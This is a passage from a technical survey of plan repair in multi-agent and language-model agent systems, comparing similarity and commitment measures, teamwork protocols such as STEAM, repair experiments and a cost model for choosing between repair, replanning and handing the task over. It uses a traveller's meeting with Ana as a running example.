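Similarity constraints are still useful when somebody has to check the new plan. Talamadupula and colleagues choose the similarity measure according to who needs to know about the changes. Other agents may have relied on the old actions, so they need to know only which ones the agent has dropped. A supervisor also wants an explanation for the new actions, so the full action-set distance fits better.

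The constraints are soft goals, which the planner may leave unachieved but incurs a penalty for doing so. If "take flight F1" were an ordinary goal, the planner would have no solution after the cancellation. Commitments can also become impossible to keep, and some matter more than others. *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, by Talamadupula and colleagues, also allows a reward for keeping a commitment and judges a new plan by its net benefit, which combines rewards, penalties and action costs.

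For example, suppose the same-day revision costs €500 and the next-day revision costs €400. With a €150 penalty for missing the 14:00 meeting, the next-day revision totals €550, so the planner chooses the same-day one. If the penalty were only €50, the next-day revision would total €450, and the planner would choose it and break its commitment to Ana. The choice therefore depends on whether someone has set a penalty that sensibly accounts for her ticket and her lost day.

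Talamadupula and colleagues rewrite the planning problem so that an existing planner can work with these goals. For similarity, they give each action from the old plan an extra effect that records its use, such as "bus taken". For commitments, the extra effect records that the agent has brought about the promised fact, such as "met Ana at 14:00". Each record becomes a soft goal. No action deletes a record, so the goal is satisfied whenever the promised event happens. If the record said only "met Ana", a meeting on any day would satisfy the goal.

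### The warehouse experiment

Talamadupula and colleagues used this method to test whether one kind of replanning can substitute for another. They invented a warehouse in which forklifts take packages off shelves and transports carry them to packagers. Packages could fall off at random places, and a forklift then had to pick them up. If a vehicle broke down, a tow-truck had to take it to a garage.

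Four kinds of fact counted as commitments in the experiment: a forklift holding a package, a package being on a transport, a tow-truck towing a vehicle, and a packager having received a package. The 48 problems included four for each number of packages from 1 to 12. The same planner, SGPlan5, replanned each problem with three objectives: to find any working plan, to keep as many old actions as possible, and to break as few commitments as possible. Every broken commitment had a penalty of 1, and the planner had 90 minutes per problem.

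Replanning with no constraints was orders of magnitude faster than the other two. Planning with the similarity objective took very long even on small problems. But SGPlan5 reused none of its earlier search, so these times don't apply to repair programs that reuse earlier search. Talamadupula and colleagues dismiss this concern by citing Nebel and Koehler, whose proof covers only the worst case.

As intended, the similarity objective produced the plans closest to the originals. But those plans generally broke the most commitments, even more than plans made from scratch.

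Talamadupula and colleagues give two reasons. First, even the most similar plan has to differ somewhere, and the actions it drops may be the ones that created the commitments. Second, an old action may no longer have the result that others expected. Suppose a package falls off a transport on its way to the packager. If the new plan still sends the transport to the packager, it keeps an old action, but the transport arrives empty.

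This is direct evidence against the idea that a planner can protect commitments just by changing its plan as little as possible, but it is not strong evidence about how much harm similarity does. Talamadupula and colleagues plot the number of broken commitments for each problem and give no averages. Nobody in the simulation had a separate plan that could fail. If a different forklift picked up a package, the researchers counted a broken commitment even if the change made no difference to the packager.

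*Planning Challenges in Human-Robot Teaming* (Talamadupula, 2014), a dissertation that includes the same experiment, lists further limits. The experiment used only one domain, which the researchers had designed themselves, and introduced every disruption into the initial state, as if a forklift had broken down before anyone started work. In a real warehouse, half the packages might already be on their way when the forklift broke down, and the planner would have to start from there.

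The equal penalties are another simplification. A late delivery to a packager may stop a whole production line, while a late handover between two vehicles may not matter. Talamadupula suggests that simulations and past records might yield realistic penalties for some applications, such as satellites in Earth orbit. It is still an open question how to weigh speed, similarity and commitments when all three matter.

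### Other measures of similarity

The action-set distance may be too crude, and a better measure of similarity might protect commitments. The distance ignores the order of actions. If a print shop plans to print Ana's posters and then Ben's leaflets, and a new plan reverses the two jobs, the distance between the plans is zero, even though Ana now has to wait for her posters.

*Plan proximity* (Patrón and Birch, 2009) proposes a measure of plan difference that takes order into account. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of actions that occurs in both plans in the same order. The difference is the number of actions outside this list, counted across both plans, divided by the total number of actions in the two plans. In the print shop example, each plan has two actions and the longest common subsequence has one, so each plan has one action left over and the difference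 is 2/4 = 0.5.

They also compare the states in which the two plans should end, by counting the facts that are true in one and false in the other and dividing by the number of possible facts. The complete measure is

*PP* = 1 − α*D*<sub>p</sub> − (1 − α)*D*<sub>s</sub>,

where *D*<sub>p</sub> is the difference between the plans, *D*<sub>s</sub> is the difference between the final states, and α sets their relative weight and is normally 0.5. Identical plans have a proximity of 1. Patrón and Birch argue that this measure is more informative than the action-set distance, but they did not test what it does for other agents.

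Talamadupula and colleagues describe another alternative, counting the causal links that appear in only one of the two plans. This count also detects some changes in the order of actions. If both plans contain the same actions but a different action supplies a needed condition in the new plan, the causal links differ even though the action-set distance is zero.

Neither measure helps Ana, because both give the two revisions of the trip the same score. Each revision replaces three actions without changing the order, so the plan difference is 6/10 for both. Each final state differs from the original one by four facts. In the same-day revision, the traveller is at H2 instead of H1 and a guest of H2 instead of H1. In the next-day revision, the reservation and Ana's instructions are for a different time. Each revision also breaks three of the four causal links between the original plan's actions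 and adds three new ones, and none of these calculations includes Ana's ticket.

In *Plan Commitment*, Babli and colleagues instead compare the objects that the plans use, such as vehicles, drivers and tools. They reason that other agents often rely on these shared resources. If one agent has announced that a van will be in a certain city by noon, another may plan to use that van in the afternoon.

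Their measure, the commitment distance, starts by comparing a new action *a*′ with an old action *a*. The two actions get:

- 1 point for each object in the old action that also appears in the new one
- half a point for each other object in the old action if the new one has an object of the same type
- 1 point if they are the same kind of action, such as two loading actions

Dividing these points by the number of different objects and kinds of action in the pair gives a similarity *S*(*a*′, *a*). The distance of a new action from the old plan π is its distance from the old action it most resembles:

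δ(*a*′, π) = min over *a* in π of [1 − *S*(*a*′, *a*)].

The commitment distance of the new plan π′ is the average over its actions:

*c*(π′, π) = (1/|π′|) Σ δ(*a*′, π), summed over all *a*′ in π′.

In an example from Babli and colleagues, a driver loads a package onto a truck, gets in, drives to another location, gets out and unloads the package. Then the truck becomes unavailable. One new plan changes only the truck, and another changes both the truck and the driver. Every action involves the truck, so all five actions change in both plans, and both have the maximum action-set distance of 10.

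The commitment distance distinguishes the two plans. The loading action involves a package, a driver, a truck and a location. If only the truck changes, the new action gets 3 points for the unchanged objects, 0.5 for using another truck and 1 for still being a loading action. The old and new actions together involve five different objects and one kind of action, so their similarity is 4.5/6 and their distance is 0.25. The distance is also 0.25 for driving and unloading, and 0.30 each for getting in and getting out, so the average over the five actions is 0.270. The average is 0.457 for the plan that also changes the driver.

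The same calculation favors the wrong revision of the trip to meet Ana. Suppose flights, transfers, hotels, rooms and times all count as objects. In the same-day revision, the flight, the transfer and the hotel each contribute 0.5, for an average of 1.5/5 = 0.30. In the next-day revision, the flight contributes 0.5, but the reservation and the message contribute only 0.375 each because they still involve the same room and the same person. The average is 1.25/5 = 0.25, so the revision that wastes Ana's ticket has the better score. If the planner stored times as start times instead of objects, as in Babli and colleagues' plans, the measure would not count the delay and the gap would be even larger.

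The commitment distance is therefore another measure of similarity, based on a different guess about which similarities matter. It works well if other agents rely on particular vehicles or tools, but badly if they rely on something happening at a particular time.

### Trials with a second agent

Babli and colleagues are the first in this line of work to test a repair measure on agents that depend on each other. Their example has two delivery agents, A and B. Agent A plans to take a package to a city by van and tells agent B that the van will be there at time 500. Agent B plans to use the van from then on to take the package to a village. B needs a van because trucks can't use the road to the village.

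Then agent A's driver becomes unavailable, and the van turns out to be in a nearby village instead of at the starting point, where a new driver and a truck are available. Both replanning from scratch and ordinary stability repair choose the truck, which solves A's problem with five actions, but B then finds no van at time 500 and loses 368 time units fetching it. With commitment repair, A's new driver walks to the village and uses the van for the delivery. This takes nine actions and 88 more time units than using the truck, but B's plan works as expected.

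The truck plan looks better on action-set distance (10, compared with 14 for the van plan), but the van plan looks better on commitment distance (0.40, compared with 0.57 for the truck plan). The van plan would also score better on plan proximity. Neither new plan shares any actions with the original, but the van plan leaves the van where A had said it would be.

In a variation, the original van is gone and the only van available is a different one. Agent B's plan then fails because it names the missing van, but B can switch to the other one without losing time. Commitment repair still chooses a van over the truck, but only narrowly (0.55 against 0.57). This choice depends on the domain description listing vans and trucks as different types. If they were the same type, the half-point for a similar object would apply to the truck too.

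Babli and colleagues built this measure into an existing planner, TFLAP. Searching only for a low commitment distance sometimes gave very long plans, because adding pointless actions that resemble old ones lowers the average. Their version, C-TFLAP, therefore alternates between extending the partial plan with the best commitment score and extending the one that seems likely to lead to the shortest plan.

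They ran 20 trials in each of three domains. The first was delivery, as in the example. In the second, two Mars rovers shared cameras and samplers that they stored in boxes. In the third, two robots moved through a building with locked doors, and A announced which doors it would unlock. In each trial, A's plan failed, A fixed it, and the researchers recorded whether B's plan then failed too. Both agents used the same method in each run. The last two columns show the average time each agent lost compared with its original plan.

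| Domain and method | B's plan did not fail | Time lost by A | Time lost by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, replanning | 15% | 34.7 | 415.6 |
| Delivery, stability repair | 20% | 53.5 | 745.8 |
| Delivery, commitment repair | 65% | 134.4 | 94.5 |
| Rovers, replanning | 40% | 2.0 | 14.1 |
| Rovers, stability repair | 40% | 2.0 | 15.6 |
| Rovers, commitment repair | 40% | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Building, replanning | 35% | 20.0 | 333.3 |
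| Building, stability repair | 35% | 20.0 | 333.3 |
| Building, commitment repair | 100% | 65.0 | 0.0 |

Stability repair protected agent B barely better than replanning from scratch did. B failed in one fewer delivery trial, and the number of failures elsewhere was the same. Stability repair never reduced the total time the two agents needed, and it increased that time in 13 of the 60 trials. These trials give almost no support to Fox and colleagues' argument that stable plans make cooperation easier.

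Commitment repair did much better in the delivery and building domains. In the rover domain, it prevented no more failures than the other methods, but B lost less time when its plan failed. B lost no time in 11 of the 12 trials with a failure, compared with 5 of 12 under replanning. This fits Babli and colleagues' argument that an equivalent tool is nearly as good as the original.

Commitment repair made agent A's plans longer. In the delivery domain, A lost about 100 more time units per trial with commitment repair than with replanning, while B lost about 320 fewer. Counting both agents, commitment repair beat replanning in 28 of the 60 trials, tied in 23 and did worse in 9. The extra effort is wasted if nobody relies on the old plan. In one delivery trial, B lost no time under either method, but A finished 137 time units early with replanning and 240 late with commitment repair.

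The failure percentages are better evidence than the times. Both agents used the same method, so B's lost time also reflects how well that method fixed B's own plan. In several delivery trials, A lost the same time under replanning and stability repair, and B's plan failed under both. But B lost about twice as much time with stability repair. Babli and colleagues note that LPG-adapt, the program they used for stability repair, sometimes lengthens plans by repeating old actions.

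A failed plan also does not always delay an agent. In two of the building trials, A's replanning made B's plan fail twice, but B still finished 100 time units earlier than originally planned.

A bigger problem is that each method used a different planner. LPG-TD did the replanning, LPG-adapt the stability repair and C-TFLAP the commitment repair. Babli and colleagues had a fourth planner make the original plans, so that none of the three would benefit from having produced them. But some of C-TFLAP's advantage could still come from the way TFLAP searches rather than from its commitment measure. The trials did not include the unmodified TFLAP, which would have shown how much. The warehouse experiment used one planner for all three objectives, so its results don't have this weakness.

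Babli and colleagues also say that they tailored the domains so that one agent's repairs would disturb the other. This is reasonable for a first test, but the percentages therefore don't predict how often commitment repair would help elsewhere. They acknowledge that the measure makes no difference when there is only one way to fix a plan, and that a plain search for the shortest plan is better when agents share nothing.

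Like the equal penalties in the warehouse, the commitment distance gives every object equal weight. Babli and colleagues concede that trying to keep all of them can lead to long plans that a self-interested agent would reject. They suggest giving more weight to the objects that matter to others, but do not say how an agent could identify them.

Soft goals require the same information from the start. Babli and colleagues point out that an agent using soft goals must first publish its plan, and the others must reply with what they rely on. Their method needs only one announcement and no replies, which suits agents that can't communicate much or want to keep their goals private. Asking is easier for the traveller. If Ana mentions her ticket, "meet Ana at 14:00" can go into the planning problem with a suitable penalty for missing it, and the planner is free to change the flight, the transfer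 and the hotel.

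## Repairing a team's plan without breaking commitments to teammates

In the trials with two delivery agents, agent A announced a plan, then changed it without telling agent B, which was left to discover that the van was missing. Teammates usually do more for each other because they share a goal. An agent in trouble can warn the others, ask for help or hand over its job.

Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* lists failures in teams of programs that lacked these habits. The programs piloted simulated attack helicopters in the mid-1990s and coordinated through rules written for particular situations. In one run, the commander broke off an attack and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the others waited indefinitely for its report. One pilot shot an enemy vehicle and told nobody, so the company planned a long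 detour around a threat that no longer existed. The developers added a rule for each failure, but new failures kept appearing. Tambe therefore gave the pilots a general model of teamwork, drawn from two theories of what it means to act together.

### What teammates owe one another

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque begin their theory of joint intentions with the difference between ordinary traffic and a convoy. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate by following the signs, but only drivers in a convoy share a goal. Cohen and Levesque call a team's commitment to a shared goal a joint persistent goal, written JPG(Θ, *p*, *q*), where Θ is the team, *p* is what the team wants to achieve, and *q* is a condition that makes *p* worth achieving.

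Suppose the traveller and Ana have agreed to meet at 14:00 to prepare a bid for a contract. Then *p* is the meeting at 14:00 and *q* is that the bid is going ahead. They have a joint persistent goal if three conditions hold:

1. They mutually believe that the meeting has not happened yet.
2. They mutually know that they both want it to happen.
3. They mutually believe that each will keep it as a "weak goal" until they both know that it has happened, cannot happen or has become pointless.

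Agents mutually believe something if each believes it, believes that the others believe it, and so on. An agent has *p* as a weak goal if it is still pursuing *p*, or if it has privately found out that *p* is achieved, impossible or pointless and is committed to making the others aware of this.

The weak goal includes a duty to tell teammates. If no remaining flight lands before 14:00, the traveller may stop trying to get there, but must still message Ana. The helicopter commander would likewise have had to message the company.

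The definition also limits replanning. If F2 lands in time, the meeting is still possible and the bid is still on, so the traveller may not switch to the next day just because it is cheaper. (The traveller and Ana could agree on a budget in advance and make it part of *q*.) But the traveller may change the flight, the bus and the order of errands without telling Ana, because none of these is part of *p*.

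However, a joint persistent goal exists only between agents that have agreed to it. One agent sends a request, the others confirm or refuse, and a single refusal prevents the commitment. If Ana had only seen the itinerary and bought a ticket, the traveller would have no duty to her under the theory, even though she would lose just as much.

Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's theory of SharedPlans describes the plan itself in more detail. The members of a group must agree on a recipe, which is a set of steps for reaching the goal. For each step, a person or subgroup must have a plan for carrying it out. The others don't need to know that plan, but they must believe that it exists and intend that the step succeeds. "Intending that" is an attitude towards someone else's action, and it gives teammates a reason to help. Ana doesn't need to know which flight the traveller is taking, but if she hears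 about a strike at the airport, she should pass it on.

Most teams have only a partial SharedPlan. The recipe may be incomplete, or nobody may yet have taken on one of the steps. When a step has no one to do it, members intend that somebody will, which can lead them to volunteer or to persuade someone else.

Joint intentions theory and SharedPlans can lead to the same message for different reasons. After reserving a room, a traveller following joint intentions theory must tell Ana if the reservation was a shared task, because that task is now finished. Under SharedPlans, the traveller tells her after working out that she cannot come to the room without knowing which one it is. That reasoning is more flexible but takes more computation.

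### Rules for repairing a team

Tambe's program, STEAM, uses joint intentions as its basic unit and arranges them in a hierarchy similar to a SharedPlan. The whole company commits to the mission, a subteam commits to scouting, and individual pilots commit to their own actions. An agent can end a team task only by updating the team's shared beliefs, which normally means sending a message. The designer can also declare that a later task needs certain information. A pilot who spots a tank therefore tells the others to abandon the flight plan and includes the tank's position, which they need to avoid it.

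To detect failures, STEAM stores how each team task depends on its members' roles. Some tasks need every role, so if the scouts crash, the task of waiting for their report has failed, even though the waiting helicopters are fine. Other tasks need only one of several roles. A role can also depend on another, as when a formation follows a lead helicopter.

If the loss of one role makes the team task impossible, the team takes on its repair as a new joint task:

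1. Each member looks for agents or subteams that are able to fill the role.
2. It rules out any candidate whose present job is itself critical to the team.
3. A remaining candidate announces that it is taking over.
4. The candidate drops its old duties that conflict with the new role.

Step 2 protects commitments directly. For example, STEAM would not move a team's only medic to a vacant driver role, because the team needs a medic. If nobody can fill the vacant role, the repair fails, and the team jointly gives up and returns to base.

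### When a message is worth its cost

A message can use scarce radio time or reveal a team's position, so STEAM compares the cost of speaking with the cost of silence. Let *B* be the benefit of ending a task in a coordinated way and *C*<sub>c</sub> the cost of a message. With probability τ, the teammates do not already know what the message would tell them, and the resulting confusion costs *C*<sub>mt</sub>. The expected values are

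speaking: *B* − *C*<sub>c</sub>
silence: *B* − τ*C*<sub>mt</sub>

so an agent should speak if τ*C*<sub>mt</sub> > *C*<sub>c</sub>.

In clear weather, the pilots don't announce that they have passed a landmark, because everyone can see it and a misunderstanding would do little harm. They do announce enemy tanks, even though their teammates have probably seen them too, because a mistake would do great harm.

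An agent may also be unsure whether the task has really failed. If the probability of failure is δ and a false alarm costs *C*<sub>n</sub>, the rule becomes

δτ*C*<sub>mt</sub> > *C*<sub>c</sub> + (1 − δ)*C*<sub>n</sub>.

Suppose that F1 is only delayed, with a 20% chance that the traveller will miss the meeting. There is a 90% chance that Ana won't know unless told. A wasted trip would cost her €200, cancelling her trip for nothing would cost €100, and a text message costs €0.10. Telling her that the meeting is off would save an expected 0.2 × 0.9 × €200 = €36 but cost an expected €0.10 + 0.8 × €100 = €80.10, so the traveller should not do it. STEAM also has a milder message, which reports a threat to the joint goal without ending the goal. Tambe assigns this message a slightly smaller benefit and no false-alarm cost, so the traveller should write that the flight is late and the meeting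 is in doubt.

Tambe compared three versions of the helicopter team. The "balanced" team used the rule, the "cautious" team always communicated, and the "reckless" team communicated only when confusion would be very harmful. In tests with four helicopters under six sets of conditions, such as poor visibility or a high penalty for communicating, the balanced and cautious teams always completed their mission, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position even under normal conditions because it didn't send a necessary message.

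The difference mattered more in larger teams. With more than six attack helicopters, the simulation of the cautious team could no longer run in real time on the available computer. In a separate transport mission, the reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, which suggests that the balanced team was still sending more messages than it needed. But when Tambe changed the scenario to make the transports arrive late at the meeting point, the reckless team performed badly, while the balanced team coped.

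The transport team used all 283 of STEAM's rules without any new coordination rules, while a simulated football team used 110 of them. But the designers had to supply the costs, and STEAM could handle only the values low, medium and high. It also had no way to negotiate, so a member that disagreed with the leader's choice of task followed the leader anyway.

### Repairing a joint plan with fewer messages

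STEAM can reassign a role, but some failures require the team to work out new actions together. Komenda, Novák and Pěchouček (2012), in *Decentralized Multi-agent Plan Repair in Dynamic Environments*, asked whether repair needs fewer messages than replanning from scratch in these cases. They accepted Nebel and Koehler's result that repair has no general advantage in computing time, but communication can be a tighter limit than computation. Underwater robots, for example, can carry powerful computers but have to communicate by slow, resource-intensive acoustic signals.

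The planner treats an action as public if it involves facts that another agent's actions also use or change, and as private otherwise. Loading a package onto a truck for an aeroplane to collect is public, while driving along a road that nobody else uses is private. The agents first exchange messages to agree on a sequence of public actions. Each agent then fills in its private actions by itself. If any agent cannot, the team tries a longer public sequence.

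Komenda and colleagues built two kinds of repair on this planner. Back-on-track repair looks for the shortest way from the current state to any state the old plan would have passed through, then follows the old plan from there. If the traveller takes the wrong bus and ends up across town, a taxi to H1 leads to the same state as the right bus would have, and the check-in, reservation and message can follow as planned.

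In lazy repair, the agents carry out whatever they still can of the old plan, skip the rest, and then plan from the state they have reached. The tested version, "repeated" lazy repair, discards an earlier repair if something else goes wrong before the team reaches it, so the plan doesn't gain a new ending after every failure. But continuing with the old plan can lead to a state from which the goal can't be reached, so lazy repair can fail where replanning would have worked.

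Lazy repair can also keep much of the old plan and still let a teammate down. Suppose the joint plan includes Ana's train ride and her walk to the hotel. After taking the wrong bus, the traveller cannot check in, reserve the room or send the message, so lazy repair skips these steps. Ana's steps still work, so she carries them out. The team plans the taxi, the check-in and the reservation only after that, when Ana is already waiting in the lobby.

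Komenda and colleagues compared both methods with replanning in simulations where some actions randomly failed to happen. They expected repair to save the most where agents must coordinate often, as in a delivery problem with trucks and aeroplanes. The table gives the results for three agents on that problem, as percentages of the replanning figures.

| Measure | Back-on-track repair | Repeated lazy repair |
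|---|---|---|
| Messages | 59% on average, 36% at best | 43% on average, 11% at best |
| Planning time | 54% on average, 34% at best | 51% on average, 12% at best |
| Steps the team carried out | 96% on average, from 72% to 130% | 81% on average, from 34% to 132% |

Repair lost this advantage when the agents had less to coordinate. It needed about as many messages as replanning for planetary rovers that shared only a communication channel at the end of the plan, and it did worse than replanning for satellites that worked independently.

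How repair compared with replanning also depended on the kind of failure. In another version of the delivery problem, the simulator randomly removed one fact from the current state and added another, which could put a package or a vehicle somewhere unexpected. Repair then did no better than replanning, and larger random changes made little difference. After a random change, the team may have no short way to return to its old plan, whereas an action that fails to happen leaves it close to that plan.

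These results come from small problems, because the planner could handle at most two points of coordination. The software also hindered back-on-track repair, since it had to test the possible return states one at a time.

In their experiments, Komenda and colleagues counted messages but not broken commitments, and a repair that needs few messages can still break commitments. Their planner uses numbered steps and no clock, so a team can return to its old sequence an hour late and still count as back on track. Their formal definition of plan difference would reflect the delay, because it compares what each agent does at each step, and inserting one action at the start can make every later step count as changed. But they don't report this difference for their repairs.

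### Teams of language-model agents

In the planner used by Komenda and colleagues, every agent has a precise description of the joint plan. Teams of language-model agents often lack one. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a test of agents that work across several devices, found that current agents could not reliably track a task's overall state, and that problems on one device often spread to others through dependencies. It recommends giving agents an explicit record of the task's state, because a growing message history is not enough.

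*OctoNest* (Yao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps such records at two levels. A coordinating agent stores the plan, the finished results and the reasons for failures, and assigns subtasks to agents on individual devices. A device agent can work through a program's API, the command line or the screen. If it can't write a file through the command line, it can try the screen without involving other agents. If the device has lost its network connection, the device agent reports what happened, and the coordinator can move the unfinished work to another device. Completed results stay in place in both cases.

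Yao and colleagues tested this on 158 tasks across two Linux and two Android devices, with and without deliberate disruptions. They compared it with an extended version of an earlier system, UFO³, which had the same three ways of operating a device. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the system completed every required step correctly on a permitted device.

| Condition | Extended UFO³ | OctoNest |
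|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 30.4 | 52.2 |
| One way of operating a device fails | 38.1 | 54.8 |
| A device cannot finish the work | 19.4 | 33.3 |
| Both kinds of disruption | 10.5 | 31.6 |
| All tasks | 22.8 | 41.1 |

Requiring a permitted device makes this a better test of commitments than checking the final result. If a task has to run on a certain phone and that phone can still do it, moving the work elsewhere counts as a failure. But OctoNest's lead was about 22 percentage points without disruptions, 21 points with both kinds, and smaller in the other two conditions, so much of the benefit seems to come from better ordinary execution. When a device could not finish its work, two thirds of the attempts failed even with OctoNest.

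*Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026) extends the same idea to a longer chain of fallbacks. A robot first tries to solve the problem itself within a limit on time and attempts, then asks another robot for help, then lets the fleet's coordinator reassign the task, and finally turns to a person. The coordinator can reassign a task only at agreed checkpoints from which another robot can continue. A robot gains no new authority from a failure, so it cannot take over another robot's equipment just because its own has broken.

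*CASCADE* (Bi, 2026) controls how many agents are contacted during repair. The plan lists what each agent has promised to deliver, to whom, how much and when. When a supplier drops out, an agent that needs its parts sends a request to a few suitable agents nearby and builds a tentative plan from their offers. The agent accepts this plan only if it meets the need and passes a "stability gate", which limits the risk and the change from the old plan. Otherwise, the agent sends the request to more agents. Once it accepts a plan, it confirms the award, and any supplier that now needs extra material sends requests of its own.

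The amount of change includes the number of promised deliveries whose quantity or time has changed. This number reflects what teammates rely on better than the action-set distance does, because a factory can rearrange its own work without changing any promise. However, every changed promise counts the same, whether a delivery is an hour or a week late.

Bi tested the method in a simulated chip factory with 20 machines and 6 robots, and in a supply network for car cockpits. The agents used mathematical optimisation, although language models could fill the same role. In the factory, the method needed less time and fewer messages than central replanning. In the supply network, the message count for central replanning includes a question to every agent and a reply from each, so it starts high. Bi also notes that the tests included no negotiation within a fixed group, which would have shown whether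 the benefit comes from adding agents to the group.

In a further test, one supplier's lead time doubled, and its customers had to choose replacements. When the agents planned for bad outcomes instead of the average one, total lateness fell from 8 time units to 3, and costs rose by only 1.4%. When the lead time increased by 20% instead, planning for bad outcomes made no difference to lateness.

Other systems borrow the idea of a transaction from databases, where it means a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to a language-model agent's sequence of tool calls. The sequence becomes final only if it satisfies the task and leaves certain conditions intact. Otherwise, the system reverses its effects or compensates for them. *SagaLLM* (2025) pairs each operation in a workflow with another that compensates for it, such as a cancellation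 for a hotel booking.

*ALAS* (Chang and Gerng, 2025) combines compensation with local repair. The affected agent first retries, reverses or delays its own step. If that doesn't work, nearby agents may reorder their queues. Each revision carries a penalty for disturbing work in progress, and the system stops reordering when the penalty exceeds the expected gain. A coordinator stores every change and alerts the affected agents. If no acceptable repair exists, execution stops so that the damage doesn't spread.

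One of their examples is a shared ride to an airport, where a new passenger or a breakdown may force the system to change pickup times it has already promised. The penalty protects those passengers only if it includes how much a changed pickup time harms them. Chang and Gerng report record results for static planning on factory-scheduling benchmarks and strong results under disruption. But they also say that classical methods consistently outperform language models on static scheduling, so the case for ALAS depends on how it handles disruptions.

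Several designs limit in advance how much of a plan a repair may change. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (2026) restricts replanning to the current subtask and leaves finished and independent subtasks unchanged. *Mnemosyne* (2026) restricts repair to whatever depends on the disruption and checks every repair the same way as any other proposed change. In *Dittany* (2026), a system for teams of agents, a repair reuses results that have already passed their checks. If no repair is left to try, the system returns those results with a list of what is still missing.

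In *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026), replanning from the old itinerary after a tourist attraction closed kept 81% of it, compared with 35% for replanning from scratch. As with the classical measurements, someone may have been relying on the 19% that was lost. Agents can reduce this uncertainty by announcing their intentions. In *ELHPlan* (2025), collaborating agents share several planned actions at a time and check them for conflicts before acting.

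### Ana's meeting, from cancellation to confirmation

Suppose a language-model agent manages the trip and the airline cancels F1 at 7:00. Ana's train leaves at 10:00. The agent can detect the cancellation from the airline's message, but it can detect the threat to Ana only if somebody has recorded what she was promised.

Researchers on multi-agent systems have a standard format for such a record, the social commitment C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). Here it would be C(traveller, Ana, Ana comes to the city, they meet at 14:00). The traveller can fulfil or cancel the commitment, but only Ana can release the traveller from it. A second commitment can set the compensation if the traveller cancels, such as a refund of Ana's ticket. This format covers one-sided promises as well as shared goals, and it gives the planner a realistic penalty for breaking a commitment.

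The agent should next warn Ana. It doesn't know yet whether F2 has a free seat, so it should say that the meeting is in doubt and that it will write again before her train leaves. If it waits until it has a complete new plan, she may already be on the train.

If F2 has a seat, the agent books it and keeps the rest of the plan. Ana needs to know that 14:00 still stands, but not which flight the traveller is on. If the agent also has to change the hotel, it should tell her the new address so she can find the room.

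If F2 is full and the next flight lands at 15:00, the agent cannot keep the commitment and must renegotiate. It should look for the smallest change that would work, such as a meeting at 17:00, before suggesting another day. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* tested similar suggestions for travel requests that had no solution. Answers that only suggested a higher budget covered 62% of the kinds of change that would have made a trip possible, while those that could also suggest another day or month covered all of them. Ana can then choose between waiting three hours in the city and staying at home, which the agent could not have decided for her.

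While Ana decides, the agent should treat the new plan as an offer, as the agents in CASCADE do. It can hold a seat and a room for 17:00 if the airline and the hotel allow it, but it should keep the 14:00 reservation. If it cancelled that reservation first and Ana then said she could only do 14:00, she could no longer make a video call from the reserved room. If she accepts, the agent books the flight, moves the reservation and sends a final confirmation with the time and the room. If she refuses, the traveller owes her the refund.

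If Ana doesn't answer, the agent should try again, as a STEAM leader does when a teammate fails to confirm, because the traveller is still bound by the old commitment. The agent also can't undo a message the way it can cancel a room. If Ana has already read that the meeting is at 17:00 and changed her ticket, a correction means she has to change it again.

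## When to repair, replan or give up

Most of the repair programs described so far replan from scratch only when they run out of repairs. But a repairable plan may not be worth repairing. Tewari compares the value of each response and derives a rule for choosing among them, which is the most explicit treatment of the question so far.

### The cost model

The model uses the following quantities. The baseline values are illustrative and have no units.

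| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Actions remaining in the plan | 30 |
| *d* | Damage depth, the share of those actions in the validation footprint | 0 to 1 |
| *V* | Value of the best plan available after the disruption | 40 |
| *c*<sub>P</sub> | Cost of replanning from scratch | 3 |
| *c*<sub>R</sub>(*d*) | Cost of repair, in computation and delay | 6*d*<sup>1.2</sup> |
| Δ(*d*) | Quality gap, the value lost by using a repaired plan instead of the best new one | 8*d*<sup>1.5</sup> |
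| δ<sub>R</sub>(*d*), δ<sub>P</sub> | Action-set distance from the old plan after repair or replanning, divided by *n* | 0.25*d*, 0.8 |
| σ | Stability price, the cost charged for each unit of distance | 0 or 0.25 |
| *W* | Value of giving up, for example by handing the problem to a person | 20 or 30 |

At baseline, a new plan has a distance of 0.8 × 30 = 24 from the old one. That could mean dropping 12 actions and adding 12 others. The three responses are worth

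repair: *V* − Δ(*d*) − *c*<sub>R</sub>(*d*) − σ*n*δ<sub>R</sub>(*d*)
replanning: *V* − *c*<sub>P</sub> − σ*n*δ<sub>P</sub>
giving up: *W*

Both repair and replanning start from *V*, so repair is better if

*c*<sub>R</sub>(*d*) + Δ(*d*) + σ*n*δ<sub>R</sub>(*d*) < *c*<sub>P</sub> + σ*n*δ<sub>P</sub>.

The right side does not depend on how deep the damage is. The left side starts at zero and grows with depth, so the two sides can be equal at only one depth. The agent should repair the plan when the damage is shallower than this and replan when it is deeper. The table compares the costs at three depths.

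| | 20% damaged | 50% damaged | 80% damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, no stability price | 1.59 | 5.44 | 10.31 |
| Replanning, no stability price | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Repair, price of 0.25 | 1.96 | 6.38 | 11.81 |
| Replanning, price of 0.25 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With no stability price, the threshold is the depth at which 6*d*<sup>1.2</sup> + 8*d*<sup>1.5</sup> = 3, which is about 0.32. A price of 0.25 adds 0.25 × 24 = 6 to the cost of replanning but only 1.875*d* to the cost of repair, so the threshold rises to about 0.65. An agent with half its plan damaged should therefore replan if there is no stability price and repair if the price is 0.25. Above a price of about 0.67, repair costs less than replanning even when the whole plan is damaged.

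An agent should give up when handing the task over is worth more than either repairing the plan or replanning. Suppose that handing the task to a person is worth 30. With a stability penalty of 0.4, a new plan is worth 40 − 3 − 9.6 = 27.4, so the agent should never replan. It should repair the plan if the damage depth is at most about 0.66 and hand the task over if the damage is deeper.

### How damage spreads through a plan

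The threshold applies to the whole footprint, so the structure of the plan matters. In a serial plan, every action depends on the one before it. If the first of *n* actions breaks, the agent has to recheck all *n*; if the last one breaks, it has to recheck only that one. If every action is equally likely to break, the average is

(*n* + (*n* − 1) + … + 1) / *n* = (*n* + 1)/2.

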